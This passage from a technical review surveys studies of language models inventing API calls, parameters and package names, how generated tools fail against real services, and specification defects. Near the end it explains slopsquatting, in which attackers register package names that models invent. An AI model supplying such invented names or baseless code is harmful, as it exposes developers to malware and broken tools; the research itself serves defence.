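A model may also have seen an interface many times, but in an older form. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It records the public functions and their parameters in each of 29 versions, and separates the functions that stayed the same throughout from those that developers added, removed or altered. Between 33% and 71% of the functions had changed, depending on the library.

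Thirteen models had to complete real calls from GitHub projects, name functions from their descriptions and write out signatures from memory, in about 124,000 tasks. In the main test, they could not use reasoning mode or look anything up. The first two columns below are average scores over several kinds of task. The last column shows how often a model gave a name that had never existed when it had to identify a changed PyTorch function from a description.

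| Model | Score, unchanged functions | Score, changed functions | Invented names, changed PyTorch functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 86 | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 86 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89 | 82 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88 | 79 | 28% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84 | 72 | 34% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80 | 69 | 34% |

The newest of these models, GPT-5.5, is from April 2026. Invented names had become much rarer since GPT-5.1, but every model still did worse on functions that had changed.

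The gap was widest for the latest library versions. On PyTorch, it grew from 5.6 points for the oldest version to 11.5 for the newest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 7.5 to 24.8 with GPT-5.1. The gap also widens for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, whose training data extend beyond the release of every version in the test, so training cutoffs alone can't explain it. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on how much code for each version existed at the time of training. They did not vary that amount, so this is an inference, but it fits the CloudAPIBench results. When a parameter is new, few examples use it, while years of existing code use the old form.

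Stating the version in the prompt hardly helped. On changed PyTorch functions, it changed the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6 by −0.1 to 1.6 points, or by 1.7 to 2.8 points with reasoning mode on. In a separate run of 16,444 PyTorch tasks, Sonnet 4.6 also had a web search tool but never used it. A developer who specifies a version therefore can't assume the model will write for that version or search for information it lacks.

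When models chose the wrong function, they almost always picked a real function that did not fit or invented one, rather than using one from another version. The newest models mostly confused real functions with each other, as the researchers describe, but this was not true of all the older models. For example, when GPT-5 had to identify changed PyTorch functions, 39% of its answers were invented names and 8% were other real functions.

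Version errors were more visible in parameters. When GPT-5.5 wrote out the signatures of changed PyTorch functions, 6.3% of the parameters belonged to another version and 6.5% had never existed. A few of the parameters counted as nonexistent may be valid, because some functions accept extra arguments. In calls within real code, the shares were 1.5% and 2.5%. A call usually needs just a few of a function's parameters, so a model can leave out those it is likely to get wrong.

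Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, asked whether models still use an old interface when the prompt describes the change. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and tested 11 models whose training data ended before then. They asked each model to write a short example using the new interface, then ran the example in the right version of the library.

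Given only a brief description of the change, the models tried to use the new interface in 75% of the examples, and 43% of those ran. Full documentation raised these figures to 93% and 66%. Altered functions were harder for the models than functions with a recommended replacement, possibly because a small change to a familiar function is easy to miss. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code added 11 percentage points to the share that ran.

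Ashik and colleagues take this as evidence that outdated patterns persist despite documentation, but their error counts suggest that the effect was small once documentation was combined with self-checking. In that setting, 195 of 2,970 examples contained no attempt to use the new interface. Only 16% of those 195, about 32 examples, used only the old function. Another 42% ignored what the update required, which may also reflect outdated patterns. Even if all of them do, the two groups together make up about 4% of all examples. Far more examples contained an attempt to use the new interface but failed to run, often because of wrong parameters.

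Both studies tested libraries, whose users can often stay on an old version. Users of a web API depend on the provider to keep the old version running, so outdated code could be a bigger problem for tools that call web services.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model that has not learned a name could decline to write the call, but Kalai and colleagues argue that current training discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-three chance of being right therefore gains a third of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose a third of a point on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more likely right than wrong. The researchers argue that guessing survives even the later training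 meant to reduce it because developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

In tests of API knowledge, models that don't know a call often have no option but to guess. Jain and colleagues instructed chat models to write only the call, and Cipollone and colleagues told theirs to output only the missing code. The error rates in both studies therefore measure how often models are wrong when they have to give an answer.

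In September 2026, Dasu and colleagues published a benchmark of impossible requests that allows a model to decline. Some requests name something that doesn't exist, and others ask for something logically or mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the responses, and its classifications matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 138.

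Across the 17 open models, 54% of responses contained baseless code, 31% declined or pointed out the problem, and 15% gave a sound answer another way, such as by correcting a misspelled name. The rate of baseless code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for Code Llama 7B. The models wrongly declined only one of the 1,547 requests that had a solution.

Larger models did better, but much more so on one type of request than on the other:

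| Model size (parameters) | Baseless code, logically impossible requests | Baseless code, things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% |
| 80 billion and more | 32% | 61% |

A probable reason is that textbooks explain why certain algorithms are impossible, but hardly anyone writes down that a particular package does not exist. A model can only infer that from never having seen the name, and it will have rarely seen the names of real but obscure packages either. If so, this is partly another problem of rare names.

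Reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent baseless code. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, wrote it for 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which does not reason first. MiniMax-M3, which does reason, had the lowest rate of all the models, but on 28 of the 361 requests in total, including eight that had a solution, it used up its output allowance without giving an answer.

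These results show that models often write code when they should decline, but they don't show that benchmark scoring is the reason. Dasu and colleagues compared existing models without varying their training, and Kalai and colleagues argue from theory and from how existing benchmarks award points. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without, and compare how often each version invents calls.

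Ignorance does not explain every case, however. In 19% of the baseless responses, the code came with a warning that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible. Such warnings appeared in only 4% of the baseless responses from the two oldest models, but in 29% of those from the three models with the lowest rates. Dasu and colleagues suggest that a coding tool could hold back the code whenever a response contains this kind of warning.

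## Tools generated from documentation, and the errors that remain

If models invent calls mainly because they do not know the right names, supplying the names should prevent most invented calls. In the CloudAPIBench experiment, a short list of arguments did prevent most of StarCoder2 3B's failures. But that experiment tested single calls without contacting any service. A finished tool has to work with a real server, which can reject a request for many other reasons.

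Two research teams generated tools from documentation in bulk and then called the real services. One team used a language model to generate the tools from ordinary web pages. The other used a program without a language model to translate OpenAPI specifications into code. The second project works as a control for the first, because its failures cannot come from a model inventing API calls.

### From a web page to a Python function

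In *ToolFactory*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from documentation written for people. They gathered pages for 167 free web APIs with 744 endpoints, and chose only services that need no key, so missing credentials could not explain a failure. GPT-4o rated the documentation as fully organised for 24 APIs, semi-organised for 134 and unorganised for 9.

ToolFactory first uses a model to extract information from a documentation page into a fixed JSON form. For each endpoint, the form has fields for the method, the URL, a description, and the required and optional parameters. Each parameter has a name and, where the page provides them, a type, a description and an example value. The form leaves out the reply format because many pages do not describe it.

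For this step the researchers trained a model, APILlama, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They left the original model unchanged and trained only 20 artificial tokens, which go in front of the page and replace about 572 tokens of instructions. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o fill in the form for every page, and human experts checked the output. The test set had 34 pages with 117 endpoints.

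APILlama found 66 of the 117 endpoints. GPT-3.5, in a mode that forces its output into the required format, found 84. APILlama was more accurate on parameters, with 92% of those it wrote matching the reference data, compared with 83% for GPT-3.5. The rest did not match, even though both models were given the documentation page. Ni and colleagues do not break these mismatches down, so some may be misread names rather than invented ones.

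Next, a script turns each form into a Python function. The script uses no model and cannot add a name that is not in the form. It recognises several ways of marking the variable part of a path, such as `:id`, `{id}` and `<id>`. It also encodes special characters and makes the tool report an error if a required parameter is missing.

Finally, ToolFactory calls each tool with the example values. A tool passes if the server returns HTTP status code 200 (success) and GPT-4o judges that the content is neither empty nor an error message. Nobody checks that the reply is right for the request, so a valid but wrong call can pass.

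One of the project's sample tools, which searches a database of Pokémon cards, makes the test even more lenient. In simplified form, it works like this:

```python
reply = requests.get(url, params={"q": q})
if reply.status_code != 200:
    reply = requests.get(url)    # try again without the parameter
```

If the model had named the parameter `query` instead of `q` and the server had rejected it, the tool would have resent the request with no parameter. If the server had then returned an unfiltered list of cards, the tool would have passed despite the invented parameter in its code.

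### Why correct descriptions still produced failing tools

Even with this lenient rule, only 50 of the 117 tools built from the human-checked reference data passed. APILlama's extractions yielded 26 working tools and GPT-3.5's yielded 25. The table shows how Ni and colleagues classified the outcomes.

| Outcome | Reference data | APILlama | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 50 | 26 | 25 |
| Server address missing | 4 | 0 | 9 |
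| No value for a required parameter | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| "Wrong parameter value" | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Status code other than 200, or another unexpected reply | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Status 200, but content rejected | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Not classified | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **117** | **66** | **84** |

Of the tools built with the reference data, 43% passed, compared with 39% of those built with APILlama. The rates are close, which suggests that misreading the page did not cause most of APILlama's failures. Its bigger weakness was missing 51 endpoints. The comparison is not exact because the endpoints it found may have been the easier ones.

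Ni and colleagues name incorrect parameter values as the main cause of failure, and estimate that these made 30% to 55% of all the tools APILlama produced fail. In the reference data, they estimate that 19 to 56 tools failed for this reason. The ranges are wide because an error code can result from a bad value or a server fault, and the researchers could not always tell which.

Even the lower figures are uncertain. The researchers assigned the label "wrong parameter value" by elimination, when a tool had all its required inputs but still stopped with a Python exception. The `requests` library in the sample tool raises an exception when a server cannot be reached or takes too long, but not when it returns an ordinary error code. Some of the errors labelled "wrong parameter value" may therefore have come from servers that no longer existed, which would not be surprising among free APIs with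 old documentation.

A wrong example value also differs from a wrong name in the code because it is a test input, which a user or agent will later replace. A tool that fails because of such a value may be correctly written, but an agent will have trouble using it if the description does not explain what kind of value to send.

### Working tools without a known value

The researchers' second experiment isolates this problem better. They used ToolFactory to build tools for 11 databases and services for research on glycans, the sugar chains found on many proteins. Each database gives the same molecule a different identifier, and the documentation often calls the parameter just "ID". The project produced 92 tools that passed the test.

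Ni and colleagues then hid the parameter values, along with everything else in the API's own documentation, and tried to find values that made each tool pass again. Their method searched a collection of values from the other APIs' documentation and replies. For each parameter, it picked up to five values with a similar description and up to five with a similar name, and tried them on the real service. They also gave GPT-4o up to ten guesses per tool and showed it which earlier guesses had failed.

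The search recovered 33 of the 92 tools and GPT-4o recovered 17. Any value that produced an acceptable reply counted, so a recovered tool did not necessarily do what a user would want. All 92 tools had worked with the right values, so the endpoints and parameter names were not at fault in the 59 that the search did not recover. Someone who saw only the failed calls could easily have concluded that the model had made something up.

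These tools date from when GPT-4o was a leading model. Newer models would probably extract more from the same pages, but they still could not recover a value that a page does not contain, though they may be better at guessing one. *Doc2Agent* (Ni, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, added a coding agent that repeatedly revises the generated tools.

### Newer models with the interface supplied

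More recent models still make mistakes when they have a complete description of the interface. *MCPGen* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 small MCP projects based on public templates for n8n, a platform for automating office tasks. Each project connects about nine tools into a workflow, where one step's output becomes another's input.

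In one task, the models wrote the missing code of individual tools. The prompt gave them each tool's signature, input and output formats, and role in the workflow. Mocks, or stand-ins, replaced all outside services, so the results do not show how often a tool would send a bad request to a real API. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 63.8% of its tools passing their tests. GPT-5.2 reached 52.2%, slightly below GPT-4o mini at 53.1%. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, would hardly match GPT-5.2 if the tests mainly measured programming skill, so many failures may come from details such as the exact output format.

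When Yang and colleagues combined all of a model's tools for a project, at most 45% of projects passed. The figures do not establish their conclusion that tools which work separately often fail in combination, because one faulty tool may be enough to make a whole project fail. If each of nine tools had an independent 64% chance of working, all nine would work in about 2% of projects. The actual rate was much higher, so the faulty tools were probably concentrated in certain projects, or the project tests were less strict than the tests for single tools.

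In another task, more relevant to illegal calls, the models received half of a workflow, a description of the whole workflow and the schemas of all the tools. They had to write the remaining steps and a program to run the whole workflow. Of 1,100 attempts, 828 failed, and 743 of those left enough information for a program to classify the error. The most common error, with 237 failures, was a call that violated a tool's schema, for example by leaving out a required field. The runtime rejected these calls before the tool's own code ran.

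So more than a fifth of all attempts ended with an illegal call to a tool whose schema was in the prompt. Some of these calls broke the schema only because an earlier step passed on the wrong kind of data. The models did not need to remember any names, but they had to track what each of several tools accepted and returned. They also had only one attempt and could not run the code, which makes the task harder than ordinary work with a coding agent.

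### Translating specifications without a model

The control comes from the researchers who carried out the census of official MCP servers. Mastouri and colleagues also built AutoMCP, which turns an OpenAPI specification into an MCP server with one tool for each endpoint. Its basic version is a rule-based program, much like the generators that produce SDKs from specifications. It follows these steps:

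1. It reads the file and takes the server's address from it.
2. It replaces every internal reference with the definition it points to, and corrects common formatting problems.
3. It works out from the file which credentials the API needs, and creates a settings file with a space for each.
4. For each endpoint, it writes a Python function that inserts the credentials, sends the request and returns the reply.

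The generator takes each path, method and parameter name from the specification, so it cannot invent one. A person then only has to fill in the credentials.

The researchers ran it on specifications for 77 APIs with 8,890 endpoints in total, and selected 2,190 of the resulting tools to test. Claude called the tools but had little to decide, because each prompt named the tool and provided valid inputs. A call succeeded if the tool loaded, the service returned a successful response and the intended effect occurred. If a tool was meant to create or change something, they checked the effect with a second request. This standard is much stricter than ToolFactory's.

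Of the 2,190 calls, 1,666 succeeded, or 76%. Nearly a quarter therefore failed with no model involved in writing the code.

All the failures came from 18 of the 77 APIs, and in 15 of those every call failed. The payment service Stripe accounted for 151 failures and GitHub for 81, together 44% of the total. Without those two services, the success rate would have been 85%. The overall success rate depends heavily on which APIs are in the sample and how many endpoints each contributes, so it is a poor estimate of how often a single tool will fail.

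The clustering also helps with diagnosis. When every tool for a service fails, the cause is probably something they share, such as the server address or the credentials. An invented parameter would normally affect only the tools that use it.

### Five defects in the specifications

Three of the researchers independently examined the logs of each failed call, and traced all the failures to differences between the specification and the real service. They found five kinds:

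| Defect | APIs affected | Share of all calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication method missing or wrong | 8 | 18.9% | The file for Apaleo, a hotel-management service, lacks the address for obtaining an access token |
| Server address incomplete | 7 | 6.8% | The file for ADP, a payroll company, has a placeholder instead of an address |
| Required header or token prefix missing | 5 | 5.5% | Notion requires a header with the API's version, which its file does not list |
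| Protected endpoint marked as public | 2 | 1.1% | The file for Notion marks an endpoint for reading a page as needing no credentials |
| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 0.2% | The file for GitLab defines a project's identifier as an integer, but the service treats it as a string |

The shares add up to more than 24% because some APIs had several defects. Most of these concern access to the service rather than the names of its operations. The authentication problems could not have arisen in ToolFactory, which used only APIs that are open to everyone.

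Correcting a defect often takes a single line. For ADP, the researchers replaced the placeholder with the real address:

```diff
 servers:
-  - url: '{{service-root}}'
+  - url: 'https://api.adp.com'
```

After this change, all seven of the sampled ADP calls worked.

A language model would probably have avoided some of these failures. The rule-based generator could use only what was in the specification, whereas GitHub's API appears in so much public code that a model is likely to send a GitHub token correctly even if the specification doesn't explain how. A model can fill such gaps correctly for familiar services, but it is likely to invent the missing details for obscure ones.

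Most of the failed AutoMCP calls followed the specification, but the service still rejected them. In the GitLab example, the service expects a string, so a program that checks calls against the faulty file would wrongly approve an integer and wrongly reject a string.

### Repair, and a new source of invention

Mastouri and colleagues then tried to correct the specifications automatically. Their repair program, SpecFix, opens the provider's documentation in a browser and uses six fixed rules to compare it with the specification. One rule flags documentation that mentions authentication when the specification has no authentication method. When a rule finds a mismatch, SpecFix sends the relevant passages from both sources to GPT-4.1, which checks whether the problem is real and, if so, writes the smallest change that would fix it.

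SpecFix covers only the first three defects in the table, which occurred 20 times across 16 APIs. It detected 19 of them and raised one false alarm. After the repairs, 2,063 of the 2,190 calls succeeded, or 94.2%. The results for individual APIs add up to nine fewer successes than this total, which also does not appear to deduct ten calls that the repairs broke. Correcting for both would lower the rate by less than a percentage point.

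Much of the improvement again came from a few services. Correct authentication details fixed all 232 failed Stripe and GitHub calls, which made up more than half of the gain.

Three of the 19 patches were wrong. In two of them, for the Milvus and VictoriaMetrics APIs, SpecFix could not recover a server address from the documentation, and GPT-4.1 inserted the placeholder `https://api.example.com`. Organisations often run these two databases on their own machines, so there may have been no single correct address, and the right response would have been to ask the user for one. In the third, the model used a standard type of access token where Red Hat Insights requires a custom identity header.

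The placeholder shows how invention can return after a generator has excluded it. AutoMCP generates code without a model, but a model has now changed the specification it works from. Every tool for that API then sends its requests to a server that cannot answer them. A check against the repaired specification would find nothing wrong, because the tools and the specification contain the same false address.

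The ten calls that worked before the repairs and failed afterwards belonged to three APIs. SpecFix took a credential requirement that the documentation gave for some requests and applied it to endpoints that were public or needed credentials only in certain cases.

Language models can also write a specification from scratch, which is useful when the API provider has not published one. *Generating OpenAPI Specifications from Online API Documentation with Large Language Models*, by Lazar, Vetzler and colleagues, presents a system that does this from web pages. But a developer who checks tool code against a generated specification needs to know that a model wrote it, because it may contain the same kinds of mistakes that the check is supposed to catch.

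### How reliable specifications are

Faults in specifications are common, though estimates vary widely. Mazhar, Wang and Mäntylä (2026) review several earlier studies in *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness*. In one, Ed-douibi and colleagues tested 91 specifications from APIs.guru, a large public collection, and 40% produced errors when a correct client called the real API, though faults in the services themselves caused some of those errors. In another, Kim and colleagues found some kind of mismatch in almost 99% of more than 1,000 specifications from the same collection.

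AutoMCP had at least one failure in 23% of its APIs. The three figures measure different things. A mismatch may be as minor as an undocumented error message, which would not stop a tool from working, and AutoMCP tested only a sample of the endpoints in larger APIs. The AutoMCP figure is the most relevant for someone generating tools, because it counts only faults that made a call fail.

Mazhar and colleagues also classify the faults described in earlier research. The examples below are based on theirs, and the last column gives the likely effect on a tool generated from the file.

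| Fault | Example | Likely effect on a generated tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rules too strict | An optional parameter is marked as required | The tool refuses valid requests |
| Rules too loose | A required parameter is marked as optional | The tool sends incomplete requests |
| Wrong method | The file has POST where the service uses GET | The tool calls an endpoint that does not exist |
| Wrong description of replies | The file requires a field that replies do not contain | The tool may reject a good reply |
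| Broken internal reference | A parameter's definition points to an entry that is missing | Generation stops, or the tool lacks the parameter |

A sixth class combines several of these faults. A specification with the wrong method is particularly misleading, because a tool that matches it will appear to contain an invented endpoint. Someone who tests only the finished tool can't tell whether the mistake came from the model or the provider's specification.

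The researchers inserted such faults into the specifications of two test systems, then ran three programs that generate test requests from a specification. Wrong methods made the tests worse on every measure. Looser rules did not change how much of the code and the specification the tests covered, but they made the requests and replies considerably worse, so this kind of fault is easy to miss for anyone who looks only at coverage.

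Some requirements cannot go into the formal part of a specification. According to Mazhar and colleagues, an earlier study of 40 real APIs by Martin-Lopez and colleagues found that four out of five had dependencies between parameters that OpenAPI cannot formally express. For example, an API might accept either a date range or a list of identifiers, but not both. A tool that offers both parameters, and a request that uses them together, would still match the specification.

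Other requirements concern the order of calls. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) proposes a format for describing APIs to agents that can record such requirements. In one of its examples, a task-management service, a program must first request a list of views to get the identifier that the next call needs. The service's documentation does not mention this, so a model can copy every name in it correctly and still write a tool that fails. Dunkel, whose company developed the format, reports that a model's first draft from documentation typically needs one or two rounds of correction, usually for authentication or for results that extend over several pages. This report is based on experience rather than a controlled measurement, but authentication was also a weak point in AutoMCP's results.

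## What an invented call does when the tool runs

Tool code that contains an invented name often looks fine until the program reaches that name. What happens then depends on whether anything checks that the name exists. Python checks function names, and a web server checks paths. Query parameters and the fields of a reply often go unchecked, and the tool continues with the wrong data.

An invented call can fail loudly, with an error message or HTTP error code that gives the developer somewhere to start looking, or quietly, with a result that looks ordinary. The code fragments below are illustrations, except for two lines that models wrote in published studies.

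### Loud failures

Python has a different error for each kind of invented name:

```python
from openai import OpenAIGym                 # ImportError
service.calendars().create(body=calendar)    # AttributeError
datetime.timedelta(year=1)                   # TypeError
```

*Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) gives the first line as an example of a model importing something that OpenAI's library does not contain. The import fails as soon as Python loads the file. If an MCP server loads this file at startup, the server does not start, and the agent loses all the server's tools, including those with correct code.

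The second line uses `create` where Google's library has `insert`. The third comes from the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which CodeGen, an early code model, had to write code that turns phrases such as "3 weeks" into a length of time. Python's `timedelta` accepts days and weeks but has no parameter for years. Both errors occur only when the program runs the line. CodeGen had put its line in a branch for the input "year", so the error would occur only when somebody entered that word. Even a call that raises an error can go unnoticed for months in a rarely used part of a tool.

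Whether an invented call raises an error also depends on the programming language. JavaScript also raises an error for an invented function, but it ignores extra arguments, and a function that takes its settings as a single object often ignores unrecognized keys. Some Python functions also accept any named argument. The same invented parameter can therefore cause an error in one SDK and go unnoticed in another.

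Errors from a web service arrive as status codes. For the calendar requests in the first section, a server that follows the usual conventions would answer like this:

```
POST /users/me/calendars                 404   no such path
PUT  /calendars                          405   the path exists, but not with PUT
POST /calendars  {"name": "Team"}        400   the required "summary" is missing
GET  /users/me/calendarList              401   credential sent in an invented header
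```

The codes do not always identify the cause of an error. Some services return 404 for a wrong method as well as a wrong path, and 404 is also the normal response when the path is right but the record does not exist. Some services also use it to hide private records from callers without permission. A developer who sees a 404 may look for a missing calendar when the path is wrong. A 401 may come from an expired token or from a specification that leaves out how to authenticate.

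An error code also has no effect if the tool doesn't check it. The `create_calendar` function in the first section ends with `return response.json()`, whatever the status. If the service describes the error in JSON, the function returns that description to the agent as though it were the new calendar. If the service sends an ordinary web page, Python raises an error about invalid JSON, which doesn't show that the URL is the problem. Adding `response.raise_for_status()` before the last line turns every error code into a Python exception.

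When an agent calls the tool, even an exception may not reach a person. The agent receives it first and may report it, try another tool or answer from memory. In the last two cases, the user may never learn that the tool is broken.

### Quiet failures

An unknown query parameter is probably the simplest way for a tool to be wrong without an error. Suppose a task-management service filters tasks with a parameter called `status`, and the model has written `state`:

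```python
requests.get(TASKS_API + "/tasks",
             params={"project": project_id, "state": "open"})
```

Many servers ignore parameters that the API doesn't define. Such a server applies the project filter, ignores `state`, and returns status 200 with every task in the project. The user asked for open tasks and gets closed ones as well. If the project has only open tasks when the developer tries the tool, the result is correct. The error does more damage when another step uses the list, for example to send a reminder to each task's owner.

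An ignored parameter can also leave a tool with too few results. If the tool requests 500 entries with `limit` but the service's parameter is named `maxResults`, the tool may get only the default first page and treat it as the complete list.

Other services reject unknown parameters with a 400 error, which makes the same mistake easy to notice. Nobody seems to have counted how many services reject unknown parameters and how many ignore them. The closest evidence concerns settings that exist but have no effect. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Apache APISIX, a program that manages API traffic. A user had set one logging plugin to leave out response bodies, but they still appeared in the log because a second plugin had the opposite setting and overrode the first. The parameter was real, but the software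 accepted its value and then did not act on it, as happens when a service ignores an invented parameter.

Invented names in the reply can be just as hard to notice. Google Calendar returns a list of events in a field called `items`:

```python
events = response.json().get("events", [])
```

Python's `get` returns its second argument, here an empty list, when the field does not exist. The tool finds no events, and the agent tells the user that the day is free. If the model had written `response.json()["events"]`, Python would have raised an error. Programmers use `get` because real replies often leave out optional fields, but it also hides references to fields that never existed.

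One case that Owotogbe and colleagues collected had this symptom but a different cause. In a note-keeping server called basic-memory, a lookup with `part-of` in the address returned results, but the same lookup with `part_of` returned an empty list even though matching notes existed. Anyone who saw only the empty list would have concluded that no notes matched.

A broad exception handler can turn a loud failure into a quiet one:

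```python
try:
    rate = client.get_current_rate(currency)    # no such function
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

The invented function raises an error, the handler catches it, and the tool converts 100 yen into 100 dollars. The handler was probably meant for network outages, but it runs on every call. The ToolFactory sample hides mistakes in a similar way by repeating a rejected request without its parameter.

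The last kind involves no invention at all. Suppose a user wants to remove a shared calendar from their own list, and the tool sends this:

```python
requests.delete(CALENDAR_API + "/calendars/" + calendar_id, headers=AUTH)
```

The correct path begins with `/users/me/calendarList/`, while the path above deletes the calendar itself for everyone who uses it, if the user has permission to do so. Confusing PUT with PATCH can also delete data. For a calendar event, Google's PATCH changes only the fields in the request, while PUT replaces the whole event. A tool that uses PUT to send only a new start and end time can therefore move a meeting but erase its description and guest list. GPT-4o probably confused these two methods in WAPIIBench.

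Zhang and colleagues describe a related danger, in which code with the wrong address or database table carries out a valid operation on the wrong server or data.

The table below lists these bugs. The last column is inferred from where each error appears, because none of the studies in this section measured who notices first.

| Bug | Symptom | Who notices first |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package or import | The program does not start | The developer, on the first run |
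| Invented function or argument in an SDK | An exception when the line runs | Whoever first uses that part of the tool |
| Invented path or wrong method | 404 or 405 | The developer, on the first real request |
| Misnamed required field | 400 | The developer, on the first real request |
| Credential in the wrong place | 401 on every call | The developer, on the first real request |
| Query parameter that the server ignores | Too many results, or only the first page | A user who knows the data |
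| Invented field in the reply | An empty result | A user who expected something |
| Broad exception handler | A plausible default value | Someone who compares the figures later, or nobody |
| Real endpoint that changes the wrong thing | Success, with the wrong data changed | The owner of the data, after the damage |

### What studies of faulty code have counted

Researchers usually sort bugs by cause or location, so their figures only indirectly show how many are quiet. The oldest of the four counts here, by Zhang and colleagues, is mainly of historical interest. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier on 230 Python tasks from real projects, with ten attempts at each task. Of the hallucinations found, 43.5% were failures to meet the task's requirements, 31.9% conflicted with general knowledge and 24.6% conflicted with the project around the code.

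The second group includes a category for API knowledge, which accounts for 20.4% of all hallucinations. This figure is not the share of invented calls, because the category also covers missing checks, poor exception handling and real functions that do not suit the task, and some invented calls fall into other categories. For example, when the model PanGu-α called `generate_default_schema()` in a project whose function is named `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`, this counted as a conflict with the project.

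Majdoub and colleagues studied only imports, in libraries that change quickly. They had models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, write 100 Python files using frameworks for building applications around language models, such as LangChain and AutoGen. They found 228 import errors across 84 of the files. They then counted errors in the same categories for five models on 300 further tasks. The table shows the counts from the 100 files and GPT-5's counts from the further tasks, and adds the likely symptom of each kind of error.

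| Import error | First study, 100 files | GPT-5, 300 tasks | Likely symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real component, wrong path | 93 (40.8%) | 35 (20.8%) | Error when the file loads |
| Import missing | 79 (34.6%) | 29 (17.3%) | Error when the line runs |
| Invented import | 28 (12.3%) | 28 (16.7%) | Error when the file loads |
| Deprecated import | 17 (7.5%) | 49 (29.2%) | Warning or error, depending on the version |
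| Unused import | 11 (4.8%) | 27 (16.1%) | None |
| **Total** | **228** | **168** | |

In the first study, 88% of the errors were of the three kinds that normally stop a program. Many of the wrong import paths were probably correct at one time. For example, LangChain's `ChatOpenAI` is now in its own package, but the models imported it from the old path. Importing from an old path can produce the same error as importing something that never existed, so the developer can't tell from the message alone whether to look for a new location or a different component.

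The other four models in the second study produced between 20 and 48 invented imports each. Mistral produced the fewest, but it made 302 errors in total, far more than GPT-5. These figures are weak evidence about quiet failures, because the researchers examined imports and checked whether the code compiled but did not run the program's logic.

Two further studies used bug reports from MCP servers, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote the code. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, analysed 407 closed reports and gave them 419 labels. Of these labels, 31.7% were for problems with tools, 28.6% for problems with the connection to the application that runs the agent, and 27.5% for problems with the server's setup. The rest were for documentation and general programming errors.

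Only 22 labels, about 5%, were in the two categories for faulty API use and misconfigured endpoints or clients. This probably understates how common such bugs are, because the researchers started with 3,282 bug reports and kept only those that concerned MCP itself, which left out a group of 110 about API configuration. Another five labels describe tools that logged an operation as successful although it had not had the intended effect, sometimes because the tool ignored a parameter.

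Of the 833 discussions of faults that Owotogbe and colleagues examined, 23.0% concerned tools, 17.6% data formats and schemas, and 17.2% stored state and configuration. They also found servers that returned a well-formed success message after the underlying operation had failed. In their survey of 55 developers, 67% had encountered faults in how a server passes on a tool's result, the category that includes these false successes, and a third had encountered configuration faults, which include ignored settings. They chose projects with many bug reports, and fewer than 5% of the developers they invited took part, so these percentages apply to the sample and not to MCP servers in general.

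People also report only the bugs they notice, so both studies probably contain too few quiet failures. WAPIIBench did not depend on anyone noticing bugs. In that benchmark, GPT-4o used real URLs that were wrong for the task more often than it invented URLs. Most of the invented URLs would have produced an error code, but many of the wrong ones might have succeeded.

### Package names that an attacker can register

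Installing an invented package normally fails at once because no package has that name. But anyone can publish a package under any unused name on PyPI, the public registry for Python, or on npm. If an attacker publishes malware under the name that a model invented, the same installation command succeeds without an error and can run the attacker's code on the developer's machine. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

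Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models provide such names. They collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models dating from January 2024 or earlier. Half of the tasks came from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages.

The name in an import statement often differs from the package's name, so the researchers could not read package names straight from the code. They took them from installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. They then compared the names with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm. Of the 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist, and these included 205,474 different names.

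The average was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate overall, 3.6%, and a small version of DeepSeek had the lowest among the open models, 13.6%. The averages were 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript.

An attacker can use an invented name only if a model gives it to other people too. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. The names that came back every time are the dangerous ones, because anyone with access to the model can find them by asking ordinary questions. But 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, which limits the number of potential victims.

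The models could often identify package names they had invented. When the researchers asked four models whether names from their own output were valid Python packages, three were right more than 75% of the time. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid. The other three seem to have had some information about which names were valid that they did not use when they wrote the code.

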